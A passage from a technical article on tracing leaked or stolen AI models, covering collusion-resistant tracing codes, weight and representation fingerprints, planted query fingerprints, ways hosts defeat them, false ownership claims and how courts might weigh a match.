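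The number of positions needed is a constant × *c*² × ln(*n*/ε), where *c* is the size of the coalition, *n* is the number of copies and ε is the acceptable chance of accusing anybody innocent. Tardos's constant was 100. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues showed in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that codes about five times shorter could achieve typical error rates, under some reasonable statistical assumptions. Laarhoven and de Weger proved that a constant of 23.79 is enough for any coalition of two or more, and that the constant falls towards about 4.93 as the coalition grows.

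For the developer with 40 partners, suppose the acceptable chance of a false accusation is one in a million. The logarithm is then ln(40,000,000), or about 17.5, which gives these code lengths:

| Colluding copies | Positions with Tardos's constant | Positions with Laarhoven and de Weger's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,000 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 15,800 | 3,700 |
| 5 | 43,800 | 10,400 |
| 10 | 175,000 | 41,600 |

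The number of recipients matters much less. With 10,000 partners instead of 40, the code would be only about a third longer. All these codes are far longer than a 128-bit payload, but a large model has room for them. If 10,000 separate weights carried each position, a code against five colluders would use 104 million weights, less than 0.1 per cent of a model with 117 billion.

The code must be longer still to survive damage to the mark. *The Blob* (2020) covers colluders who can erase some of the positions where their copies agree. If they erase 20 per cent, the code has to be about 1.56 times as long.

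These codes might also make it possible to mark each server separately and still identify the partner. One part of the code could be the same in all of a partner's copies, and another part could differ from server to server. A partner that compared its own copies would find only the positions that differ, so under the marking assumption it couldn't alter the part that identifies it.

### Testing the codes on neural networks

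The marking assumption is less reliable when the owner reads a mark from a model's answers. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González first applied Tardos codes to this case in 2023. Each position in the code is a secret image, and the symbol at that position is the label a copy gives the image. If one copy labels an image "cat" and another labels it "ship", a model made by averaging the two may answer "frog", which matches neither colluder's copy and is useless as evidence.

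*BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) simulates collusion during training to try to keep merged copies traceable. Several data owners train an image classifier together, and a central server sends each of them a differently marked copy. The server also averages pairs of copies and trains the marks so that the merged model labels secret images with one of the two labels assigned to those copies. It also adjusts the secret images so that small differences between copies produce different answers. The standard set-up had 20 data owners and 250 secret images, and some tests had 40 or 60 owners.

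Without the collusion training, averaging two copies usually made the leak untraceable. With it, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues always identified at least one colluder when two owners averaged their finished copies. With five colluders, they missed none of the coalitions for one combination of network and dataset, but 54 per cent for another. Copies leaked early in training could also be harder to trace, which matters in shared projects because every participant receives many intermediate versions.

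The researchers also measured false accusations. The theory assumes that the secret images have no connection with their labels, which might not hold because BlackCATT adjusts the images. With the limit on the false accusation rate set at one in a million, no false accusations occurred, but there were far too few tests to confirm such a low rate, so the researchers raised the limit to 10 per cent. They then accused an innocent owner in at most 4.2 per cent of cases after real leaks, and made a false accusation for 8.4 per cent of 250 unrelated models. Both rates are below the limit, so the theory seems to be a reasonable guide at this scale.

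BlackCATT has so far worked only on image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues expect generative models to need an extra component that converts their output into a similar form. The method also relies on a completely trustworthy central server, which has access to every copy and every mark.

Liu and colleagues tested collusion on language models. With 16 positions and a pool of 100 recipients, they identified every member of coalitions of up to 20. With 1,000 recipients the limit was 8, and with 10,000 it was 5. A Tardos code would need thousands of positions to guarantee this against any strategy that the marking assumption permits.

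The difference arises because the colluders in these tests average their weights, and the developer has the resulting file. The developer can then measure what share of the colluders had each symbol, which is much more informative than a single symbol per position. If four colluders had symbols A, A, B and C, the averaged weights contain half of the change for A and a quarter each of the changes for B and C. Colluders who combined their copies less regularly could make these shares misleading. The tests therefore show that PPMoE resists plain averaging, while a sufficiently long Tardos code offers protection against colluders whose method the developer can't predict.

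Another defence against collusion is to make any merged copy unusable. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) presents marks that do this for image generators. It argues that they are preferable to tracing codes because existing marks for such models may not hold enough bits for a long code, and because a tracing code only helps after the colluders have made their copy. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues object that this kind of defence can't work in shared training, where the participants' updates have to combine successfully. A company with 40 licensees doesn't have that problem, since its customers have no obvious legitimate reason to merge their copies.

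## Can an unmarked model be recognised from its weights?

A developer that never marked its copies, or whose marks did not survive, can still examine a leaked file for features that training left there by accident, which researchers call intrinsic fingerprints. Reading them from weights requires both that file and the original. In tests on published models, the best methods recognised descendants even after hundreds of billions of tokens of further training. But every identical copy has the same fingerprint, so a match can show which model the file came from but not whose copy leaked.

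### Why separately trained models have unrelated weights

Training starts from random weights, so two developers who use the same design and data will normally start from different weights. Training doesn't make the two sets of weights converge, partly because the units inside a layer are interchangeable. A unit that responds to dates might be number 17 in one model and number 4,002 in the other. Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from the parent's finished weights and usually changes them only slightly.

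In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the weights of Meta's LLaMA-7B with those of other models. They wrote out each model's weights as one long list and calculated the cosine similarity between lists, which is 100 per cent if the lists are proportional and close to zero if they are unrelated. Ten descendants of LLaMA-7B scored between 99.5 and 99.9 per cent against it. At 99.5 per cent, the total change was about a tenth of the size of the original weights. Four models of the same size from other training runs scored between 0.3 and 1.5 per cent.

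The researchers also tried to train a descendant model to be less similar to its parent. As the similarity fell, the model quickly deteriorated until it scored no better than chance on standard tests.

### Products of weights that survive reordering

Comparing weights directly is easy to defeat, because developers can write down the same model in many ways. Renumbering the units in a layer, or enlarging one set of weights and shrinking another to compensate, changes the list but not the model's answers. Zeng and colleagues therefore compare products of weights. If someone replaces 2 × 6 with 3 × 4, both factors change but the product is still 12. In a language model the factors are large tables of weights, and HuRef uses three products from a layer:

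- M_a = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ
- M_b = X W_V W_O Xᵀ
- M_f = X W₁ W₂ Xᵀ

W_Q and W_K determine which other tokens the layer attends to, and W_V and W_O determine what information it takes from them. W₁ and W₂ belong to the feed-forward part, which processes the result. X contains the numbers that represent selected rare tokens, because later training should change these numbers least. HuRef calculates the products for the last two layers only, then compares models by the cosine similarity of their products.

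Thirteen descendants of LLaMA-7B had similarity scores between 82.6 and 99.97 per cent when compared with it, while four separately trained models scored between 0.03 and 3.2 per cent. Across 28 independent models with between 774 million and 180 billion weights, pairs scored 0.38 per cent on average. Zeng and colleagues also compared 51 descendants with 18 base models, and the highest-scoring base model was the true parent every time. This test was easier than a real investigation, because the true parent was always among the candidates.

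The products could reveal information about a secret model, so HuRef includes a way to publish the fingerprint without revealing them. A neural network converts the products into a picture of a dog, and related models give similar pictures. A cryptographic proof shows that the owner calculated the picture from the model it had committed to. People who compared the pictures were right 94.7 per cent of the time. With a similar proof, an owner could compare its secret model with a public one without revealing the secret model's weights.

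### Comparing internal representations

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare representations, which are the numbers a layer produces while the model processes a text. Their method has three steps:

1. Give both models the same 200 texts and record the numbers that one layer produces for each text.
2. For each model, make a table of how similar the numbers are for every pair of texts.
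3. Calculate how closely the two tables agree, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The tables are 200 by 200 whatever the models' size, so the method can compare a model with a smaller version of itself. Renumbering the units does not change the score. Descendants of Llama 2 7B scored 0.96 against it on average, and unrelated models scored 0.24.

Zhang and colleagues also retested HuRef's products on models that other developers had made from Llama 2:

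| Descendant | What its developers did | HuRef | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | Trained on 370 million tokens | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | Trained on 13 billion tokens | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Code Llama | Trained on 500 billion tokens | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Llemma | Trained on 700 billion tokens in all | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | Pruned most of the weights, then retrained | 0.35 | 0.97 |

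Zhang and colleagues are too harsh in treating HuRef's low scores as failures. Llemma's score of 0.23 is about seven times the highest score that Zeng and colleagues reported for a model unrelated to LLaMA-7B. Under REEF, 0.23 would be an ordinary score for unrelated models, so the two scales need different thresholds. The retest may also be faulty, because it gave a reordered copy of Llama 2 a HuRef score of only 0.19. Reordering should leave the products unchanged, and reordered copies of two other models scored above 0.98.

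REEF still worked well after Zhang and colleagues removed up to 90 per cent of the weights in some parts of the model. It also recognised all three parents of a model made by averaging their weights, with scores between 0.94 and 0.96.

Its scores are harder to interpret for FuseLLM, which combines Llama 2 with two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT, by learning from their outputs. FuseLLM scored 0.9996 against Llama 2, 0.67 against OpenLLaMA and 0.62 against MPT. Zhang and colleagues count all three as correct identifications. But FuseLLM's weights are almost identical to Llama 2's, so it probably inherited none from the other two, and an investigator of weight theft would want a negative result for them. FuseLLM and Llama 2 also have nearly the same representations, so Llama 2 should score about 0.6 or more against both OpenLLaMA and MPT, if the researchers used the same layer and texts throughout.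 Two models with no common ancestry could then score 0.6.

### A p-value for independence

A similarity score is more useful if the investigator knows how often unrelated models score as high. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test the hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. If they did, the numbering of units in one model has nothing to do with the numbering in the other, and the models should look no more alike in their original order than after a shuffle. The simplest version of the test works like this:

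1. Measure the distance between the two models' weights.
2. Shuffle the units of one model without changing what it computes, and measure the distance again. Do this 99 times.
3. Rank the 100 distances from smallest to largest and divide the original's rank by 100. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent.

If the original distance is the smallest, the p-value is 0.01. A p-value of one in a billion would take a billion shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster test. For each layer, it pairs the most similar units in the two models and checks whether the paired units have the same index. Unit 17 in one model tends to match unit 17 in the other if the models are related, while the pairing is random if they are independent. The test converts the agreement in each layer into a p-value and combines these p-values.

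Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had negligible p-values. For Llama 2 and Code Llama, the value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the software to represent. Meta trained Llama 2 and the original LLaMA separately, and that pair had p-values of 0.60 when the test used weights and 0.25 when it used representations. The test also recognised Llemma, which had received further training equal to more than a third of Llama 2's original training. Comparing the models' predictions was much less reliable, because Code Llama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the original LLaMA's did.

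An owner who uses this test can set the false-positive rate by choosing the threshold, as long as the owner trained its own model in the usual way. This holds whatever the supplier of the suspect model may have done. The owner can't guarantee a limit on missed descendants, because renumbering the units defeats the test.

Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust version that first works out which units in the two models correspond. It can compare models of different sizes, and they used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably reused in two smaller models. It could still detect a descendant after the researchers retrained any one of its 32 feed-forward blocks from scratch. Its results behaved like p-values on 141 independent pairs, but there is no proof that they always will.

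Both versions treat a distilled model as independent of its teacher, which is the right answer for an investigator looking for stolen weights.

### Models with several ancestors

A model's ancestry can be complicated. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, examined NVIDIA's Nemotron family, which includes models built on Alibaba's Qwen, on Meta's Llama and on NVIDIA's own base models. For each Nemotron model, the researchers used features of the weights to find the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184, and used behaviour to find the 100 most similar in a catalogue of 1,159. They then counted how many of these were Qwen models.

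| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

The order matches NVIDIA's documentation and would arise by chance only about once or twice in 100,000 tries, but the effect is modest. A Nemotron model built on Qwen had about three Qwen models among its 15 nearest neighbours by weights, compared with about two for a model chosen at random. Other Nemotron models with Qwen ancestry probably took many of the remaining places, so the count understates the connection. The study doesn't give an error rate for deciding whether one particular model descends from another, and Chang and colleagues warn that similarity alone does not prove derivation.

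NVIDIA's own models resembled Qwen more in behaviour than in weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain this, although the two catalogues and methods differ in other ways too. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), likewise describes attribution without a mark as generally probabilistic. It adds that weight fingerprints are typically weak after distillation or merging unless their designers planned for it.

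Shared ancestry can also mislead an owner. NVIDIA made AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek had made from Qwen. An independence test would therefore find it related to many other companies' Qwen derivatives, even if those companies had taken nothing from NVIDIA. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, the Mistral model that a customer's employee leaked, descends from Llama 2, so it is related to every other model built on Llama 2 70B. To prove that such a file was its own, an owner would have to show that it was closer to the owner's version than to the public ancestor.

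### Did Huawei's Pangu come from Alibaba's Qwen?

On 4 July 2025 a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving Pangu Pro MoE, which it had published four days earlier, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had "upcycled" the smaller model, meaning that it had copied the model's layers into a larger mixture-of-experts model and continued training.

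Their evidence was the spread of the weights, which they measured by calculating the standard deviation of each of the four attention tables in every layer. This gave each model four curves running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves to a common average and spread, then correlated Pangu's with Qwen's. The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

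Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The Decoder reported that Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend hardware. It also reported that the accusation had been deleted from GitHub.

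The accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code, zhangxinyue (2025) reported. Huawei said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but a company can reuse Qwen's code and still train its own weights.

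The correlation is weak evidence. The method reduces billions of weights to four short curves, with one number per layer, and ignores how the individual weights are arranged. Neighbouring layers also tend to be similar, so the points on a curve aren't independent. If the spread of weights rises steadily with depth in two unrelated models, their curves will correlate strongly. Some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9, not far below Pangu's 0.927. Yoon and colleagues did not measure how often independent models score above 0.9, so their paper doesn't show how surprising Pangu's score is.

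They did have some supporting evidence. Known descendants kept their parents' curves, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen. The feed-forward weights of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also followed similar curves. This justified a closer look, but neither the correlation nor Huawei's denial settled where Pangu's weights came from. Because both companies had published their models, outsiders could apply a stronger test to the files, such as an adapted version of Zhu and colleagues' robust test.

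A similar dispute in 2024 ended with an admission. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the team behind Llama3-V acknowledged using another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without proper attribution, and withdrew its own. Proof of lineage would not have revealed a theft of weights in either case. Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-14B for anyone to download, so the dispute over it was about credit and honest documentation, and there was no leak to trace.

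### Searching a library of a million models

False positives matter much more when an owner searches a whole library than when it tests one suspicious file. Suppose a public library holds a million models, 20 of them descend from a stolen model, and the test recognises all 20. The number of innocent models it flags depends on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Innocent models flagged | Share of flagged models that are real descendants |
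|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 95% |

If a test wrongly flagged one innocent model in 1,000, 98 per cent of the models it flagged here would be innocent. The owner would need a false-positive rate of around one in a million to treat a match as strong evidence by itself.

Such a low rate is hard to demonstrate by experiment, because researchers would have to test about three million unrelated pairs without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident of it. A test that raised no false alarms in 141 pairs could still have a true false-positive rate of about 2 per cent, which would mean wrongly flagging 20,000 models in this library. Zhu and colleagues' basic test avoids this problem because its false-positive rate follows from the mathematics. An owner could set the threshold at one in a billion and expect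 to flag no unrelated models.

Even then, the threshold controls only one kind of mistake. If the stolen model was built on a public one, and 50,000 models in the library have the same ancestor, the test should flag all 50,000 because they are related to the stolen model, though not through the theft. The owner could avoid many of these matches by first removing any model that is at least as close to the public ancestor as to the stolen model, but might then miss some heavily altered descendants of the stolen model.

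### Knowing the make but not the rifle

If every holder received an identical copy of a model, an intrinsic fingerprint can identify the model but not whose copy was leaked, however small the p-value. Similarly, a firearms specialist can often recognise a rifle's make and model without its serial number. The investigator then knows which factory to ask, but the factory may have sold thousands of the same rifle.

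Sometimes the copies differ by accident. If a hospital fine-tuned its copy and that copy leaked, the leaked file should be closer to the hospital's version than to the original. HuRef shows this effect in Chinese-Alpaca, which scored 97.4 per cent against Chinese-LLaMA, the model it was made from, but 91.4 per cent against LLaMA, from which both derive. Similarly, a developer that issued updates in March and June might find that a leaked file matched the March version, and rule out anyone who had received only the June one.

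Such a difference, like the Iraqi triangle on the Russian AKM, points to a later holder. But to make the comparison, the developer needs a copy of each version, including any that its customers made, and a customer that leaked the model has little reason to hand over its version.

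## Can a stolen model be recognised from its answers alone?

An owner can compare weights only if it can obtain the suspect file, and a company that sells access to a stolen model has no reason to publish the weights. The owner can often only send questions and read the answers, like any other customer.

Owners can train a model in advance to give recognisable answers to secret questions, so that they can recognise a copy later. The best of these query fingerprints survive the changes an honest customer might make, but they are far less reliable when a host is trying to hide the model. Even a clear match doesn't always mean the weights were stolen.

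### Planting a secret question

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early scheme for models that generate text. It has four steps:

1. The owner makes up ten questions. Each is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT".
2. The owner assigns all ten the same answer, the Japanese word for hedgehog.
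3. The owner briefly trains the model on the ten pairs, mixed with 50 ordinary instructions to preserve its normal behaviour.
4. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the questions and looks for the hedgehog.

The training took less than a minute on one processor for a model with 13 billion weights. All 11 models in the study learned the answer and still gave it after fine-tuning on other data.

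*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) lists five qualities that researchers generally want in a fingerprint. It should be harmless (the model works as well as before), effective (a marked model reliably gives the expected answer), unique (other models don't give that answer), robust (the fingerprint survives changes to the model or its settings) and inconspicuous (the host can't tell a test from a customer's question).

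The hedgehog scheme's questions are conspicuous because no ordinary customer sends them. Plain questions are less conspicuous, but other models are more likely to give the same answers. Training a model to answer plain questions oddly also damages its normal behaviour more.

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, focused on uniqueness. The model's owner writes ten questions but can't choose the answers. A hash function, a calculation whose result nobody can predict without carrying it out, picks each answer from a list of 256 short replies such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". The calculation uses all ten questions, so changing one changes every answer. This makes it hard for somebody to note how another company's model happens to reply and then present those replies as a fingerprint.

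The owner needs only two correct answers out of ten. In tests, unmarked models gave the expected reply to a question less than once in 1,000 tries. There are 45 ways to choose two questions from ten, so the chance that an unmarked model gets at least two right is about 45 in a million. A marked model that gives each answer 90 per cent of the time will almost always get at least two right.

### Thousands of questions

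A secret question may work only once, because the host might learn it from the test. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a way to plant thousands. Each question is the first 16 tokens of an ordinary sentence. The owner ranks the tokens that the model might produce next and excludes the most likely ones, which together account for 80 per cent of the probability. The owner then picks one of the next three in the ranking at random and trains the model to prefer it, which produces a sensible but slightly unusual continuation.

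The researchers planted 24,576 of these fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B with little effect on its scores in standard tests. An owner could then run 24 separate tests, each with 1,024 new questions. The researchers measured survival only for sets of up to 8,192 fingerprints, and more than 60 per cent of those remained after ordinary fine-tuning.

A large supply of fingerprints also lets the owner plant different questions in each recipient's copy and trace a leak from the answers. The main difficulty is again that recipients can combine their copies. Russinovich and colleagues calculate that resisting this would take at least *N*(*N* − 1) fingerprints for *N* copies, or 1,560 for a developer with 40 partners.

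### Fingerprints without fixed answers

Newer schemes mostly avoid fixed answers, which a small change to the model can disrupt. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) hide a statistical bias in everything the model writes on one subject or in one language, which was French in their main tests. At each step, a secret key and the previous token determine which quarter of the vocabulary is "green" and which three quarters are "red". The owner trains the model to choose green tokens more often when writing French. To check a suspect model, the owner asks it many questions in French and counts the green tokens.

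About 25 per cent of the tokens in unmarked text should be green. In a single answer of 200 tokens, the share would reach about 34.5 per cent by chance only one time in 1,000. In 10,000 tokens, the equivalent threshold is 26.3 per cent. A bias too small to be convincing in one answer can therefore be strong evidence across many. Gloaguen and colleagues asked 1,000 questions, at a cost of about 20 cents, and set the false-positive rate at one in 1,000. They detected the fingerprint every time on three models, in 25 common deployment scenarios and five designed to be especially hard for their method.

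Making the mark this robust also worsens the model's writing in French. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, repeated the set-up with Llama 3.1 8B and used another language model to score its creative writing in French. The average score fell from 7.76 to 3.73. Accuracy on a French benchmark fell only from 64 to 61 per cent, so a developer who looked only at benchmarks would hardly have noticed the decline. Hwang and colleagues propose a sparser mark that favours a green token only if its score is already close to that of the model's top choice. Each answer then contains less evidence, but the owner can make up for this by asking more questions.

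In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) train the model on more than 300 short texts about six invented people in two families. To check a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of each text and measures how closely its continuation matches the real second half. The owner then repeats this with comparison texts. The score is the probability that a family text gets a closer match than a comparison text, so 50 per cent means chance and 100 per cent means perfect separation.

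KinGuard scored 100 per cent on unaltered models and between 62 and 100 per cent after fine-tuning. An unmarked Llama 2 scored 55 per cent, so a score of 62 is weak evidence. The KinGuard paper claims that the method consistently outperforms a rival called ProFlingo, but its figures for Llama 2 don't support this. After fine-tuning on one dataset, ProFlingo scored 74 per cent and KinGuard 62. ProFlingo's score is the share of its questions that drew the expected answer. An unrelated model should score close to zero, so 74 per cent is much stronger evidence on ProFlingo's scale than on KinGuard's.

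In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to stop giving its usual answers to 100 ordinary questions, and use the missing answers as a fingerprint. Judged by answers alone, the fingerprint fell from 100 per cent to 82 per cent after 1,000 steps of further training, 55 per cent after 5,000 and 18 per cent after 20,000, as the model relearned what it had lost. Missing answers are also weak evidence on their own, because a service that refused every question would count as a perfect match under the scoring rule for answers. The owner would first have to show that the service answers similar questions normally.

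### Ordinary changes and hostile hosts

Designers tend to get better results from their own fingerprinting schemes than their rivals do. The table compares three teams' results after fine-tuning their own fingerprinted models with the results others got later. Xu and colleagues retested the first two schemes while evaluating KinGuard, and Gloaguen and colleagues retested the third.

| Scheme | Designers' result | Rivals' result |
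|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Every fingerprint survived | 0% on Llama 2 and Llama 3, 12.5% to 87.5% on Qwen2.5 |
| Chain & Hash | A 99% chance of two correct answers within 25 tries | 0% in eight of nine tests, 10% in the other |
| Scalable fingerprints | More than 60% survived | No detection in six fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B |

Some of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Gloaguen and colleagues, for example, took a scheme designed for models that continue a text and adapted it to models that hold a conversation. They also set a demanding threshold. Nasery and colleagues had shown that if an owner asks *M* questions, having chosen each answer from *k* candidates, the chance that an unrelated model gives *m* or more of the answers is at most exp[−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²], provided *m* is above *M*/*k*. With 1,024 questions and three candidates, *m* must be at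 least 401 for this bound to fall below one in 1,000.

The formula allows for an unrelated model that gives a third of the planted answers by luck. The original Llama gave only 1.4 per cent of them on average, or about 14 of 1,024. A suspect that gave 300 of them would look very much like a descendant, but it would count as a failure in the retest. The scheme's true robustness is probably between the two teams' results.

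The results given here for Instructional Fingerprinting, the scalable scheme, KinGuard, ForgetMark and the sparser watermark come from tests that covered only ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning, merging with another model, lower precision and different settings. The tests of Chain & Hash and the French watermark also included some deliberate attempts to hide the fingerprint, which a company running stolen weights has a strong reason to make.

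In the study that lists the five qualities, Nasery and colleagues tested ten schemes, including several described above. They found that hostile hosts could defeat nine of them at rates of 94 per cent or more, and the tenth at 65 per cent.

Designers have two main replies. One, made by Russinovich and colleagues, is that a host has to disguise its answers to every customer, which adds expense and can make the service worse. This would deter some hosts, but the 2025 study found that hosts could hide a model while keeping it useful, so an owner can't rely on this deterrent.

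The other reply is to design for a hostile host from the start. *iSeal*, by Xiong, Wu and colleagues, uses a separate program that scrambles text with a secret key. The owner trains the model to recover the original text from the scrambled version. A thief who takes the weights doesn't get the key. The tester accepts answers that are close enough and uses an error-correcting code to repair some of the damage from tampering. Xiong and colleagues report complete success on 12 models against more than ten kinds of interference. The 2025 study did not include iSeal, so the same outside attackers have not yet tested it.

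*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a scheme that recovers an owner's signature from the pattern of many answers, so losing a few answers doesn't destroy it. The signature reportedly survives fine-tuning, pruning, lower precision, merging and altered questions. These results are useful for enforcing a licence against a careless customer, but they don't show how well the scheme would work against a determined thief.

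### Matches without stolen weights

A service can give the owner's secret answers without having a copy of the weights. It may be forwarding its customers' questions to the owner's API, perhaps through a stolen account, or to a partner that is allowed to host the model. The owner can check the first possibility by sending the suspect service a secret question and then searching its API logs for that question. If it appears there, the problem is unauthorised access.

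Distillation is harder to rule out. Nasery and colleagues note that a model trained on watermarked text can inherit the watermark. If a rival collected many French answers from the owner's API and trained on them, its model might show the same bias towards green tokens even though the rival never had the weights. A fixed secret question is less likely to cause this confusion, because the rival would probably never have asked it.

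An investigator could guard against this by giving the version behind the public API a different fingerprint from the copies sent to partners. A match with a partner's fingerprint would then suggest that the API was not the source. But the partner's own service could still be the source if outsiders can query it.

### False claims of ownership

A dishonest company could also use a fingerprint to claim ownership of a model it had nothing to do with. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023). False claims succeeded against every scheme they evaluated, including claims to the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service.

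Independently trained models often make the same mistakes, and the accuser exploited this. It prepared images that many such models would mislabel in the same way, then presented the shared mistakes as a fingerprint of its own model. The accuser needed suitable training data but no access to the model it meant to claim, which did not have to exist yet.

Registering a fingerprint first does little on its own to prove who owns a disputed model. *FIT-Print* (2025) points out that a fraudulent developer can register a fingerprint that transfers to other models, wait, and then claim any model that somebody else registers later. The earlier timestamp would support the false claim even though it was genuine.

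Unrelated language models can easily give the same answers by coincidence, since they learn many of the same facts. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) warns that this may happen with natural questions, and describes a method that recognises a model without planting anything in it. Such methods suit an owner that released a model unmarked, but they are also easier to abuse. Xiong and colleagues object that anyone with API access to a model could find such features and claim to own it.

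A planted answer gives better protection if the claimant could not choose it, as in Chain & Hash. The owner can also show that the model did not give the answer before it was planted and that many independent models don't give it.

### What would convince a third party

An owner who wants to convince an outsider that a model matches its own has to prepare before any dispute begins. Liu and colleagues, in their study of false claims, set out a procedure in which the owner commits to the evidence by publishing a hash of the model, the questions, the answers and its own identity, with a trusted timestamp. The hash doesn't reveal the questions, but anyone can later confirm that the owner hasn't changed them. The commitment should also fix the scoring rule, so that the owner can't adjust it after seeing the answers.

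Early commitment also protects the stated error rate, which holds only if the claimant had one try. Under Chain & Hash, an unrelated model passes about 45 times in a million. A claimant who privately tried some 22,000 sets of questions on another company's model could expect to find one that passed by luck, and could then present it as the only set tried. A commitment made before the other model existed rules out this search. iSeal also prevents the claimant from choosing the secret key, which a registration authority draws at random from about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

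A neutral tester, not the owner, should then send the questions to the suspect service, the owner's committed model and a range of independent models, and keep all the raw answers. If the independent models pass too, the fingerprint is not evidence of copying. The tester also has to set the pass mark before seeing the claim. Liu and colleagues explain that this is difficult because a pass mark just above the best score of a few independent models lets more false claims through, while one based on the worst score of known copies misses more stolen copies.

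A fingerprint may stop being useful once an owner reveals its question and answer in a lawsuit. Xiong and colleagues point out that the defendant could pass them to others, who might remove that fingerprint before the next case. An owner with thousands of questions can disclose a batch and still have enough for later cases, but an owner with only ten would need the tester to keep them confidential. The defendant, however, will reasonably want to examine the evidence against it.

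Finally, the error rate has to account for every service the owner tested, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm, as in a search of a large model library. With the French watermark, the owner could compensate by requiring a slightly higher share of green tokens. If 27.6 per cent of 10,000 tokens were green instead of 26.3 per cent, the probability of a coincidence would be about one in a billion. That figure would not account for the possibility of fraud or a faulty test.

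Two genuine fingerprints in one model can also help show who had it first. If a thief adds its own fingerprint to a stolen model and claims to be the owner, the thief's version will contain both fingerprints, but the owner's committed original will contain only the owner's. Russinovich and colleagues resolve such disputes using the earliest public version of the model. That doesn't work for weights the owner never published, so the owner would have to let the tester examine the original privately.

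### How a court might use a match

Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, US federal judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use and whether specialists generally accept it. Query fingerprints would probably do well on testing and publication. An owner could also state the chance of a coincidental match. The lack of an agreed procedure would be harder to defend, as would the large differences in results between teams that tested the same scheme.

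Hosts can easily hide a fingerprint, but this matters less to a court than to an owner searching for stolen models. It does mean that a negative result doesn't clear the defendant. A defendant facing a positive result has to explain why an innocent model would give the secret answers, and the research on false claims would help more with that than the research on hiding fingerprints.

Gloaguen and colleagues write that a legal claim of ownership typically needs evidence in addition to a match, such as records of training data, computing logs or electricity bills. They also noted in 2025 that no precedent had established whether the restrictive licences on open-weight models are enforceable, so an owner could prove where a model came from and still lose.

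A match may be most useful for persuading a judge to order an inspection of the weights. Xiong and colleagues object that handing a defendant's weights to anyone who asks would let false claimants steal them. A court could instead appoint an independent expert to compare the two files without giving either party the other's model. If each copy carried a different mark, the expert could also read the mark and check it against the owner's register of copies.

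## What do the known leaks show, and who does the fieldwork?

In each of the best-known model leaks, someone put a model on the internet and other users worked out what it was. Owners confirmed some of these identifications. NovelAI and Mistral also said where their models had leaked from, but neither said that an identifying mark had led it to the source. None of these cases appears to have ended with an expert interpreting such a mark for a court.

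### NovelAI and LLaMA

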